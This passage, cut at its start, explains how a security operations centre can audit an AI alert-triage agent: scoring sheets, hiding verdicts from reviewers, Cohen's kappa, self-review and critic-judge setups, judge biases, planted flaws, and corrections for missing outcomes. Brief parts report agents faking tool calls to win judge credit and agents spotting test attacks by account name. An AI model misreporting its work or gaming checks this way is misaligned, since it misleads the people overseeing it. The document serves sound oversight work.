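| Facts | The trace supports every stated fact | Only a minor fact lacks support | A fact that the verdict depends on lacks support |
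| Search | Every required query ran correctly | A gap remains but could not change the verdict | A gap remains that could change the verdict |
| Reasons | The verdict follows from the reasons under the SOC's rules | It follows, but the rationale omits some contrary evidence | It does not follow |
| Focus points | They are specific, answerable and in a sensible order | One is vague or out of order | None could count against the hypothesis, or an urgent one is missing |
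| Confidence | The score fits the verdict under the SOC's cost threshold, and the rationale explains the remaining doubt | The score fits, but the rationale ignores the doubt | The score conflicts with the verdict |

The reviewer skips the focus points for a closed alert. Faithfulness has no row because testing it usually means running the agent again.

The overall score should be the lowest score on the sheet, not the average. Suppose a closure scores 2 for search, reasons and confidence but 0 for facts, because the log contradicts the sign-in history that the closure relies on. The average is 1.5 out of 2, which looks good, but the SOC has no good reason to close the alert. Khanna and colleagues applied the same principle when they multiplied a prompt's accuracy by the lowest of its five quality ratings.

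This rule makes false flags more common. If a reviewer wrongly gives a sound record a zero 5% of the time on each of five checks, and the errors are independent, 23% of sound records will get at least one zero. Requiring two reviewers to find the same flaw independently would reduce false flags, but if each finds 70% of real flaws, both will find only 49%. A better solution is for the reviewer to cite the log entry or missing query behind each zero, and for a colleague to check it.

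The triage sheet also needs an "other" row for unexpected flaws, and a zero in that row should count the same as a zero in any other row. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a model judge that reviewed conversations with a coffee brand's ordering agent. The judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation. In 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about errors in confirming orders or tracking the customer's cart, and 113 of those conversations got a brand-voice mark. None failed, because the software that decided whether a conversation passed did not use the judge's scores.

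### What the reviewer sees, and when

Reviewers should not see the outcome at all, given the experiments on outcome bias. They do need to see the verdict eventually, but it should come last:

1. The reviewer reads the alert and the trace, then writes down a provisional verdict.
2. The reviewer reads the rationale, with its conclusion removed, and scores the facts and the search.
3. The reviewer sees the verdict, the focus points and the confidence score, and completes the sheet.

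The trace comes first because a reviewer can often guess the verdict from the rationale. Focus points come last because a list of them usually means the agent escalated the alert.

The best evidence for hiding the verdict comes from Microsoft's trial of its own phishing triage agent. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) asked 167 security analysts to judge 25 reported emails each. One group saw the agent's verdicts and short justifications, and a control group worked without the agent. Bono planted some wrong verdicts, including "not malicious" verdicts on malicious emails, and gave them plausible justifications adapted from those for harmless emails.

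| | Without the agent | With its verdicts and justifications |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails caught despite a planted "not malicious" verdict | 83% | 54% |
| Harmless emails passed | 65% | 86% |

Seeing the agent's verdicts made analysts better at passing harmless emails but much worse at catching emails it had wrongly closed. Wrong "malicious" verdicts had no clear effect. Bono concludes that analysts add little by rechecking emails the agent labels harmless. For an audit, the control group's results suggest having analysts check those emails without seeing the verdict instead.

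The trial can't show how much a fluent justification contributes, because the verdict, the justification and the order of the emails all changed together. The analysts also knew that about 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were right. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people rely too heavily on AI, but reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easier than doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they saw the AI's recommendation also reduced it. To make checking easier, the agent's rationale should link each fact to its log entry.

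In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), SOC practitioners ranked over-reliance as a greater concern than invented facts. The paper proposes an experiment that would vary the reasoning and citations shown to analysts.

An analyst who worked on a case with the agent is also a poor choice to review the agent's work on it. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) report in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* that analysts at the university SOC reused the agent's output in their closing reports in more than 90% of the cases studied. Those reports are not independent evidence that the output was good, though it may well have been.

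### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

If two reviewers score the same records separately, the SOC can measure how often they agree. But when most rationales are sound, two reviewers who pass nearly everything will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of records on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each reviewer flags a record. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

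Zhang and colleagues provide a real example. Two annotators looked for defects in 80 conversations without seeing the model judge's scores, notes or verdicts. The published totals give this table:

| | B found a defect | B found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A found a defect** | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| **A found none** | 1 | 64 | 65 |
| **Total** | 9 | 71 | 80 |

The two annotators agreed on 72 of 80 conversations, or 90%. Chance agreement is (15/80 × 9/80) + (65/80 × 71/80), or 74.2%. Kappa is therefore (0.900 − 0.742) / (1 − 0.742), or 0.61, with a 95% interval from 0.33 to 0.83. Seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one annotator had missed, so B missed at least six.

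High agreement can come with a very low kappa. In *AgentLTL*, a model judge and a rule-based program each assessed whether the answers in 1,917 traces were grounded. They agreed on 77.6% of the traces, but kappa was only 0.09 because both rejected most answers and would have agreed on about 75% by chance.

Agreement scores also depend on the statistic used. *AStockArena* (2026), a test of AI financial agents, compared two sets of annotations that agreed 94.4% of the time. Kappa was 0.48, but Gwet's AC1, which also corrects for chance, was 0.94. A SOC should therefore report the full table of agreements and disagreements alongside any single score.

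A low kappa may mean that the scoring sheet is unclear, and the reviewers can improve it by discussing their disagreements. The SOC should calculate kappa from the scores they gave before that discussion. Reviewers can have a high kappa and still be wrong, because two people who overlook the same kind of flaw will give matching scores.

### Agents that review their own work

Human review is slow, so a SOC may want a model to do some of it. The cheapest option is to have the agent review its own verdict. Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification, two of the approaches Tsegai and colleagues tested on ALERT-BENCH, do this. The table shows how self-review changed the results on 1,247 alerts. The last two columns are calculated from the published totals.

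| Approach | Wrong verdicts repaired | Right verdicts broken | Change in attacks caught | Change in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 16 | 79 | −6 | +57 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 25 | 132 | −54 | +53 |

Both approaches caught fewer attacks and raised more false alarms after the review. Self-Refine retrieved no new records for 74 of its 95 changes, so it was usually reinterpreting evidence it already had.

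The agents ran on GPT-4.1, and a newer model may be better at reviewing its own work. A SOC can test this on old alerts with established outcomes by counting how many wrong verdicts the review corrects and how many it changes from right to wrong.

### A separate critic and judge

AIDA, the system that Tsegai and colleagues built after this study, gives the review to separate agents:

1. A strategist gathers evidence, proposes a verdict and cites the supporting entries.
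2. A critic receives the alert, the proposal, the strategist's confidence and the evidence, but not the strategist's private reasoning. It checks whether the evidence supports the stated facts and looks for contradictions or important gaps.
3. A judge reads the proposal, the criticism and the evidence. It can decide the case or ask for specific evidence and another round, up to a limit of three rounds.

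On the same 1,247 alerts, the judge reversed 31 of the strategist's proposals, including the earlier case of seven mail logins. All 31 reversals were correct, and all were of benign alerts that the strategist had proposed escalating. The review therefore prevented false alarms but did not correct any missed attacks, so AIDA's low miss rate came from the strategist's proposals.

To find out what each role contributed, the researchers removed them in turn and ran the system on 300 alerts, 54 of which were attacks. These counts follow from the published rates:

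| Version | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Strategist decides alone | 4 | 5 |
| Critic decides, no judge | 3 | 9 |
| Judge decides, no critic | 2 | 4 |
| Full system | 4 | 1 |

The version in which the critic made the final decision scored significantly worse than the full system on F1, which combines missed attacks and false alarms. Removing the critic made no significant difference, and the full system used 2.4 times as much text as the version without one. With the costs in the earlier example, the version without a critic would be the best of the four, because two extra missed attacks cost far more than three false alarms. However, these counts are too small to settle which version is better.

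The experiment also does not show whether hiding the strategist's private reasoning from the critic helped, since the critic never saw it in any version. Hiding it is still a sensible precaution, because a critic that reads a persuasive argument may adopt its assumptions.

The effect of extra rounds also depends on the model. With GPT-OSS 120B, they corrected seven wrong proposals and made no correct ones wrong. With the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, they corrected 18 but made 33 correct ones wrong.

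### How well models judge reasoning

In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as judges of research agents. They took recorded traces, planted one flaw in a copy of each and asked the models to score both versions. A model succeeded if it gave the original a higher score. The best success rate was 45.7% for flaws in reasoning and 54.5% for flaws in tool use. These rates are low partly because a tie counted as a failure. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are no longer the newest, so current judges may do better.

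Judges did better when they scored individual steps. GPT-5.4's success rate on flaws in the agents' reasoning rose from 37.1% for whole traces to 55.7% for single steps. An error in one step can have little effect on an overall score, which is another reason not to average the scores on a triage sheet. But judges found some flaws, such as shallow reflection, more easily in the whole trace. A model judge should therefore check each step and then read the whole trace.

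Judges do better on simpler questions. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), the best judge was 90.9% accurate at deciding whether an agent had completed a task on a phone. Averaging scores also helps. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), model judges and two chemistry researchers scored how well ten AI models reasoned about experiments. Their average scores ranked the ten in much the same order, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.92. A model judge may therefore be good enough to compare two triage agents but not to decide whether a particular rationale is sound.

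Judges can also give credit for work that an agent only described. *OmniStepBench* (2026) used a second model to recheck some of a judge's positive scores and found 143 that the evidence didn't support. Some of these were for agents that wrote text resembling a tool call without making one. This is another reason to have a program check the tool calls first.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, list several biases that earlier research has found in model judges. A SOC can test for three of them:

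- **Position bias** is a preference for whichever answer comes first, or last. The SOC can swap the order of two rationales and see whether the preference changes.
- **Verbosity bias** is a preference for longer text. The SOC can add sentences that contain no new information and see whether the score rises.
- **Self-preference** is a preference for text from the judge's own model. The SOC can have a judge from another developer score the same rationales. TORA and VERA run on the same model, so VERA may be too ready to accept TORA's hypotheses.

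Model judges can also miss successes when traces are long. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three older judges that decided whether agents had completed tasks on websites. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes with short traces, but only 18% to 48% of those with long ones. Longer tasks may have been harder to judge for other reasons. Even so, a SOC that makes its agent search more before closing an alert should check that its judge doesn't start rejecting sound closures because their traces are longer.

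### Measuring a reviewer with planted flaws

A SOC can measure a reviewer's error rates without waiting for outcomes. It starts with records that at least two people have carefully checked and found sound, then plants one flaw in each record in half of the set. For the payroll clerk's alert, it might change the number of refused prompts in the rationale or cut the mailbox search in the trace to six minutes. The reviewer then scores all the records without knowing which ones were altered.

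*Time to REFLECT* gives useful rules for planting flaws. Each edit should be small and plausible and leave the rest of the record unchanged, so that a change in style or length doesn't reveal the flaw. Two people should then confirm that the original lacks the intended flaw, and that the edit added it without introducing any other major flaw.

A reviewer who flags 70 of 100 flawed records and passes 90 of 100 sound ones has an estimated sensitivity of 70% (95% interval about 60% to 78%) and an estimated specificity of 90% (about 83% to 94%). The test records should include every kind of flaw on the scoring sheet, and the SOC should calculate sensitivity for each kind, because a reviewer who notices every wrong number may still miss most inadequate searches.

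Planted flaws may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the SOC should add some flawed records from past investigations to the test. Reviewers may also look harder when they know half the records are flawed. To avoid this, the SOC can slip a few test records into each week's ordinary work. Human reviewers should take the same test as model judges.

### Correcting the flaw count

The share of rationales that a reviewer flags is not the true flaw rate, because it includes false flags and leaves out missed flaws. If *f* is the flagged share, the true rate is approximately

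(*f* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening. If a reviewer with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 20% of rationales, the true flaw rate is (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1), or about 17%.

In 1,000 rationales, about 167 would be flawed and 833 sound. The reviewer would flag 200 in total, 117 of them flawed and 83 sound. The correction gives a better estimate of how many rationales are flawed, but it doesn't identify which 83 flags are false or which 50 flawed rationales the reviewer missed.

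The result depends heavily on specificity. The same 200 flags would imply a true flaw rate of about 6% if specificity were 83%, the low end of the interval above, and about 22% if it were 94%. The SOC may therefore need several hundred sound records in its test to get a useful estimate.

The correction also fails if the reviewer flags too few flaws. With no flags, the formula gives a flaw rate of zero or less, whatever the true rate is. In a batch of 100 conversations that Zhang and colleagues studied, the automated check flagged none, but human review found 23 distinct defects.

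A judge's error rates measured on one agent may not apply to another, because the judge may assess the other agent's traces more or less accurately. Ameur and colleagues demonstrated this in a partly simulated comparison of four agents, using the same sensitivity and specificity to correct every agent's success rate. The corrected estimates were off by an average of 24.5 percentage points for the worst-affected agent, and none of the 250 simulated comparisons ranked all four agents correctly.

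They recommend having people check a random sample of each agent's records and using the difference between the human and model scores to correct the total. In the same comparison, this reduced the largest average error to less than 0.3 points. In a simple version, a model judge flags 20% of an agent's 1,000 rationales, and people review 100 chosen at random. The judge flagged 20 of those 100, but the people find only 16 flawed. The judge's rate was therefore four percentage points too high in the sample, and the corrected flaw rate for all 1,000 is 16%. This treats the human scores as correct, so the SOC still needs to test its human reviewers with planted flaws.

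## What late and missing outcomes do to the evaluation

A SOC can use the outcomes it does learn to check both the agent and its reviewers. But these outcomes arrive late, mostly concern alerts that the agent escalated, and sometimes come from people who had already seen the agent's verdict. Each problem distorts the evaluation differently and needs its own remedy.

### How long attacks stay hidden

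Dwell time is the number of days an attacker spends in a network before anyone detects them. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, which investigates intrusions, puts the median for 2025 at 14 days, up from 11 a year earlier. The median was 122 days for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that attackers install on equipment such as routers, lasted 393 days on average. Companies commonly delete logs after 90 days, so by the time someone discovers such an intrusion, it may be impossible to tell whether an early alert was part of it.

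Dwell times cover only the intrusions that someone eventually detected. In 34% of Mandiant's cases the victim first learned of the intrusion from an outside organisation, and in 14% from the attackers. A SOC that relied on its own investigations would not have known the outcomes of nearly half of these intrusions until one of those parties contacted it.

### The 3CX alerts

In March 2023, many companies at first mistook true alerts about a desktop app for false ones. The app was made by 3CX, an internet phone software company. SentinelOne, whose security software raised many of the alerts, saw a spike in detections from 22 March, and customers asked on 3CX's forum whether these were false alarms. According to Techdirt's *3CX Knew Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms*, some customers wrote exceptions for the app, and 3CX did not reply until 28 March, when a support worker told customers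 to contact SentinelOne.

Nick Galea, 3CX's chief executive, explained the company's reasoning in CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*. He said security products had often flagged the app by mistake. The company uploaded it to VirusTotal, where no product flagged it, and "we just left it at that". Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023), a repost of a story from The Register, adds that a second check a few days later gave the same result.

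On 29 March CrowdStrike reported that the official app contained malware, which it linked to North Korean hackers. Huntress (2023), another security company, sent its customers 2,783 incident reports about malicious copies and found that the malware waited seven days before contacting the attackers' servers.

If a SOC had evaluated its triage agent on 28 March, it would probably have counted these closures as correct. VirusTotal and the software's maker both supported them, and a search for suspicious connections from a newly infected machine would have found nothing.

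A reviewer could still have questioned the closures on 22 March by asking how often those searches would expose an attack. A clean VirusTotal result is weak evidence about new malware, and it did not explain why the app was injecting code into other programs, one of the behaviours SentinelOne had flagged. This criticism is easier to make in hindsight, and frequent false alarms were a valid reason to doubt the alert, but the evidence for the criticism was available on the first day.

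### Recent closures look better than they are

If a SOC counts every closure as correct until someone proves otherwise, its newest closures will look best. Suppose that every month an agent closes 20 alerts about attacks that will eventually come to light. The table uses invented discovery rates to show what the SOC would know on 30 June.

| Month of closure | Average age on 30 June | Share of missed attacks discovered by then | Known missed attacks |
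|---|---|---|---|
| January | 5½ months | 90% | 18 |
| March | 3½ months | 80% | 16 |
| May | 1½ months | 65% | 13 |
| June | 15 days | 50% | 10 |

The agent's performance hasn't changed, but it seems to have nearly halved its misses since January. If the SOC had introduced a new prompt in May, it might have credited the prompt with the apparent improvement.

The SOC can avoid this by comparing closures at the same age, for example by counting only the misses discovered within 30 days of each closure. It would then have to leave out June until the end of July. For a quicker estimate, it can divide the known misses by the share it expects to have discovered by now. For June, that gives 10 / 0.5, or 20 misses.

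The shares have to come from old closures, because recent ones include only the attacks that came to light quickly. Neither method accounts for attacks that nobody ever discovers. Until a SOC has investigated a closed alert, it should record the outcome as "unknown", not "benign".

### Why closed alerts rarely get an outcome

The agent's verdict largely determines which alerts investigators look at, and so which outcomes the SOC learns. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes the same difficulty in bail decisions, where if the judge detains a defendant, the court can't see whether they would have failed to return. Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published a correction for it in 1983.

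Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate the correction with an invented example of 500 people screened for cancer. An abnormal scan corresponds to an escalated alert, a normal scan to a closed alert, and a biopsy to an investigation.

| Scan | People | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the group |
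|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 50/75 × 100 = 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 5/40 × 400 = 50 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only a tenth of the people with normal scans had a biopsy, so that count leaves out most of the cancers the scan missed. After correcting for this, the estimate is that the scan caught 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

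The correction assumes that doctors chose people for biopsy based only on the scan. A SOC usually reopens a closed alert for another reason, such as a call from a worried employee. Reopened alerts will therefore include a higher proportion of attacks than other closed alerts, and applying their attack rate to every closure would overstate the number of missed attacks.

The estimate also depends on very few cases. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers, the corrected figure would have been 77%. With one cancer it would have been 87%, and with none, 100%.

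When outcomes are recorded only for selected cases, the relationship a model learns from them can reverse in the other cases. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models on electrocardiograms from patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive heart test. Among such patients, the models were fairly good at identifying those who later had a blocked artery treated, with an AUROC of 0.740 to 0.770. Among untested patients, they ranked the risk of a serious heart problem within 30 days worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.381 to 0.478. The two groups had different outcome measures, which may explain part of the drop.

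Schubert and colleagues attribute the reversal to how doctors choose patients for the test. Someone with a normal-looking electrocardiogram is tested only if something else worries the doctor, so tested patients with normal-looking electrocardiograms are unusually likely to have disease. A triage agent trained only on investigated alerts could learn a similar false pattern. If investigators open quiet-looking alerts only after an employee reports a problem, such alerts will seem more dangerous in the training data than they usually are.

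Retraining can make the gap permanent. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a setup in which the model's threshold determines which outcomes anyone observes. A triage agent that always closes a certain kind of attack would likewise never get an example of that attack to learn from.

A SOC can recover some missing outcomes if its analysts differ in how readily they escalate and it assigns alerts to them at random. Lakkaraju and colleagues used such differences between decision-makers in a method they call contraction. The SOC could run the agent on the alerts of the analyst who escalates most. That analyst will have escalated some of the alerts that the agent would close, so those alerts will already have an outcome. The comparison still can't reveal attacks behind alerts that both the analyst and the agent would close.

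### When the reference verdict copies the agent

A reference verdict is not independent if the person or agent giving it has seen the triage agent's answer. VERA read TORA's rationale and hypothesis before investigating, and its records came from a random generator, so its agreement with TORA is very weak evidence that TORA was right. Eyes on the Glass reports that VERA rated 11 of the first 16 cases "probable" rather than "confirmed". That caution was sensible, but the alerts had no real activity behind them that could have proved either rating right.

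The same problem can arise in a working SOC. Elastic reports that the share of correct verdicts from agents in its own SOC rose from 60% to 92% after it gave them more context, including instructions for each detection rule, staff records and 30 days of past cases. It counts a verdict as correct if it matches the reason the analyst chose when closing the case.

When accuracy was around 60%, analysts had stopped reading the agents' summaries, so their decisions were fairly independent. Later, they read the summary before closing the case, and Elastic has since added a button that closes a case as "AI Correct" in one click. Some of the increase in accuracy is probably real, because the added context is what a good analyst would look up. But analysts may also have accepted verdicts they would once have questioned. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts caught far fewer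 of the malicious emails it had wrongly passed.

Elastic also feeds analysts' decisions back to the agents, and one agent's prompt instructs it to treat those decisions as the truth. If an analyst accepts a wrong closure, the agents will have a precedent for closing the next similar alert.

A SOC can measure how much analysts' agreement with the agent depends on seeing its verdict by hiding the verdict in a random sample of cases. If analysts agree with the agent 92% of the time when they see its verdict and 80% when they don't, 80% is the better estimate of its accuracy.

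### Investigating a random sample of closures

The most direct remedy for missing outcomes is to investigate a random sample of closed alerts. Suppose an agent closes 10,000 alerts in a year, and the SOC investigates a random 600 of them and finds three attacks. The estimated miss rate is 3/600, or 0.5%, which implies about 50 missed attacks among the 10,000 closures. The 95% Wilson confidence interval is about 17 to 146 missed attacks.

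Suppose investigators also confirmed 150 attacks among the alerts the agent escalated. Before the sample, the agent appeared to have caught every attack. Judging by the sample, it caught about 75% of them (150 of about 200), with a range from 51% to 90%.

Even if the 600 investigations found no attacks, the agent could plausibly have missed as many as 50, because the upper 95% confidence limit after finding none in *n* cases is roughly 3/*n*, or 0.5% here.

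The sample is only useful if the SOC handles it properly:

- Software should pick the alerts at random when the agent closes them, before anyone has read the rationales.
- The SOC should save the relevant logs at that moment, because they may be gone when the investigation starts.
- Investigators should receive the sampled alerts mixed in with escalated ones, without the agent's verdict, and investigate both equally thoroughly.

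Escalations and sampled closures need equally thorough investigation because a weaker check misses more attacks. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that a test looks better than it is when researchers use a stronger check for positive results than for negative ones. A SOC would make the same mistake if it investigated every escalation fully but only glanced at the sampled closures.

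Even a full investigation can miss an attack. If investigators recognise 80% of attacks, the estimate of missed attacks based on the three they found rises from 50 to about 63.

At 75 minutes each, 600 investigations would take 750 hours, or more than 14 hours a week. At the earlier figure of 500 each, they would cost 300,000. Stopping three attacks that would each have cost 100,000 would save the same amount, but only if investigators reached them in time. Some attackers move too fast for investigators to do so. Mandiant found that when one group broke in and handed its access to another in 2025, the median time between the break-in and the handoff was 22 seconds.

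### Sampling weak rationales more heavily

A SOC may prefer to spend its investigators' time on the closures that look least justified. It can do this and still estimate the total, as long as it knows each closure's chance of selection and no closure has a chance of zero. The estimate is

missed attacks = sum over the attacks found of 1 / (chance that the SOC selected that closure).

Suppose that reviewers rate 1,000 of the 10,000 rationales as weak, and the SOC investigates 300 closures from each group.

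| Rationale | Closures | Investigated | Attacks found | Closures that each investigated one represents | Estimated missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1,000 | 300 | 6 | 3.3 | 20 |
| Strong | 9,000 | 300 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **600** | **7** | | **50** |

Without the weights, 7 attacks in 600 investigations would imply 117 missed attacks, more than twice the correct estimate.

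This sample found seven attacks, compared with three in the simple random sample, but its estimate of the total is no more precise. The one attack found among closures with strong rationales accounts for 30 of the estimated 50. If investigators had found none in that group, the estimate would have been 20, and if they had found two, it would have been 80. A SOC that mainly wants an accurate total could get a slightly more precise estimate than a simple random sample gives by investigating about 130 closures with weak rationales and 470 with strong ones.

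More elaborate methods can make better use of the same investigations. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines this kind of weighting with a model that predicts the missing outcomes. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which deals with rare but severe losses, ranks possible checks by how much uncertainty each would remove relative to its cost. By the same principle, a SOC could investigate more closures on its most critical servers, even if attacks are no more common there than elsewhere.

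### Test attacks

A SOC can also create alerts with known outcomes by staging harmless attacks on its own network. Mandiant recommends that a red team, a group that imitates real attackers, run such tests regularly. The SOC learns at once whether the agent escalated the alerts, and it can test rare attacks that might not otherwise occur for years.

Suppose the red team triggers 60 alerts and the agent closes three of them, a miss rate of 5% (95% range about 2% to 14%). If the agent missed real attacks at the same rate, the 150 it caught would imply about eight misses (range 3 to 24), compared with the 50 estimated from the random sample (range 17 to 146). The ranges overlap slightly, but such a large gap would suggest that the test attacks were easier to recognise than real ones.

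Test attacks may be easier than real ones because the red team often uses well-known techniques, or because something reveals that they are tests. If every test comes from an account named "redteam-02", the agent can escalate it without examining the activity. The SOC should use ordinary accounts and machines, store the list of tests where the agent can't access it, and run harmless activity from the same accounts. Afterwards, it should remove the tests from the agent's memory and case history. Otherwise the agent may learn to expect far more attacks than the SOC really receives.

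Generated alerts such as Teheran's are cheaper and can isolate a single rule, but they test only the situations their designer thought of. According to Eyes on the Glass, Teheran plans to move on to simulated data from several sources, and then to honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract real attackers.

### Replaying past incidents

A SOC can also test the agent on alerts from old incidents whose outcomes are already known. These alerts are realistic, but the agent may have access to information that did not exist at the time. A current language model may have been trained on reports of the 3CX attack, and VirusTotal now has much more information about the app than it had on 22 March 2023. The agent might therefore escalate the alert today even though it would have closed it at the time.

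For a fair replay, the SOC has to restore the data as it stood when the alert arrived. Saved query results may not be enough, because the agent could run a query that nobody ran at the time. The SOC therefore needs a copy of the logs. The SOC should also cut off the case history at the time of the alert. Elastic's agents search the past 30 days of cases for the same rule, and in a replay that search could return the investigator's conclusion about the alert being tested.

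Changing the names of companies, files and domains makes a famous incident harder for the model to recognise, but the sequence of events may still identify it. It is safer to use unpublished incidents from the SOC's own network, or ones that happened after the model's training data ends.

Replays also can't include incidents that nobody discovered, so an agent could catch every replayed incident and still miss the kinds of attack that the SOC has always missed.

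### Do low reasoning scores predict errors?

Once outcomes arrive, a SOC can test the reasoning audit itself. If reviewers can recognise bad reasoning, verdicts with low scores should turn out wrong more often than those with high scores. This property is called predictive validity. The test has to follow a fixed order:

1. Reviewers score the rationale and trace within a day or so of the verdict. The SOC then locks the scores and saves them with the agent's confidence score and the type of alert.
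2. The SOC picks verdicts for full investigation at random, whatever their scores.
3. Investigators establish the outcomes without seeing the scores.
4. After a fixed period, such as 90 days, the SOC compares the scores with the errors.

Reviewers can't go back and score old verdicts, because knowing the outcomes would influence their scores. It matters that the closures to reopen are chosen at random, because a SOC will otherwise naturally reopen those with low scores and find more errors among them partly because it looked harder there.

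The scores must also add to what the SOC already knows. In this invented example, low scores seem to be a strong warning sign.

| Type of alert | High score: wrong verdicts | Low score: wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing domains | 9 of 900 (1%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |
| Unusual sign-ins | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| **All alerts** | **29 of 1,100 (2.6%)** | **81 of 900 (9%)** |

Overall, verdicts with low scores are more than three times as likely to be wrong. But within each type of alert, the error rate is the same whatever the score. Sign-ins are harder to judge and also get lower scores, so the SOC could have predicted the errors just as well from the type of alert.

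With more varied data, the SOC can use a logistic regression:

log-odds of an error = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × confidence + *b*₂ × reasoning score + a constant for each type of alert.

The SOC fits this formula to older verdicts, once with the reasoning score and once without it, then uses both versions to predict errors in newer verdicts. If including the score doesn't improve the predictions, it doesn't help predict errors beyond what confidence and alert type already provide. The SOC can repeat the comparison for each row of the scoring sheet, since the score for the search might predict errors even if the score for the focus points does not.

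The hardest part is collecting enough errors. In the earlier example with weak and strong rationales, six of the seven missed attacks had weak rationales. Even if the ratings were meaningless, seven attacks would split at least that unevenly between two equal samples about one time in eight. A SOC that finds only a few missed attacks a year may need several years of data. It can add wrong closures from its test attacks, though reviewers may recognise test attacks more easily than real ones.

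Published triage research offers only indirect evidence that scores for reasoning predict errors. The scores from CrowdStrike's calibrator identified more reliable verdicts, and the link between empty searches and missed attacks on ALERT-BENCH suggests that a reviewer's score for the search could predict errors. But both results may reflect how difficult the alerts were rather than how good the reasoning was. Neither experiment tested whether a reviewer's score, fixed in advance, helps predict errors once confidence and type of alert are taken into account. A SOC should therefore not assume that good scores mean fewer missed attacks until it has run that test on its own alerts.

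### When the criteria change before the outcome arrives

A SOC may also change its triage criteria while it waits for outcomes. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an outside address whose alerts once required escalation. After the company blocks the address at its network boundary, analysts can dismiss them. An old verdict to escalate then looks wrong by the new standard, although it was right at the time.

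REFINE, a triage system tested on alerts from a large company's SOC, repeatedly rewrites an agent's instructions. It accepts a version only if the agent escalates every alert in a set of 100 past ones that analysts had escalated. The researchers then tested the agent on 150 later alerts of each of four kinds. For three kinds, it caught every alert that analysts had escalated. For the fourth, which concerned suspicious programs, it caught an average of 80.7%. One of the three perfect results rests on only five threats, so the true rate for that kind could be as low as 57%.

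The instructions also became less efficient. For alerts about stolen password data, the agent's agreement with analysts fell from 90.7% to 53.7% because it escalated many alerts that analysts dismissed. The researchers attribute this partly to overfitting, meaning the instructions fitted the first set of alerts too closely.

Chen and colleagues recommend checking samples of closed alerts and, when performance slips, rebuilding the instructions from only the latest alerts. This keeps the agent in line with current practice but discards old examples of rare attacks, which are hard to replace.

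A SOC can keep those examples if it records the outcome separately from the action that its rules required. A recorded outcome such as "the machine was infected and the firewall blocked its connection" stays true when the rules change, so the SOC can apply the current rules to it if "escalate" may no longer be the right verdict. The labels in the REFINE experiments were analysts' decisions to dismiss or escalate, so they combine the outcome with the required action.

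Each record should therefore include the version of the rules, prompt and cost threshold in force at the time. The SOC can then judge the agent's past performance by the old rules, and rerun old alerts under the new ones before deciding how much authority to give it now. TORA's verdicts changed after Teheran rewrote its prompt, and without such a record an evaluator could mistake that change for inconsistent reasoning.
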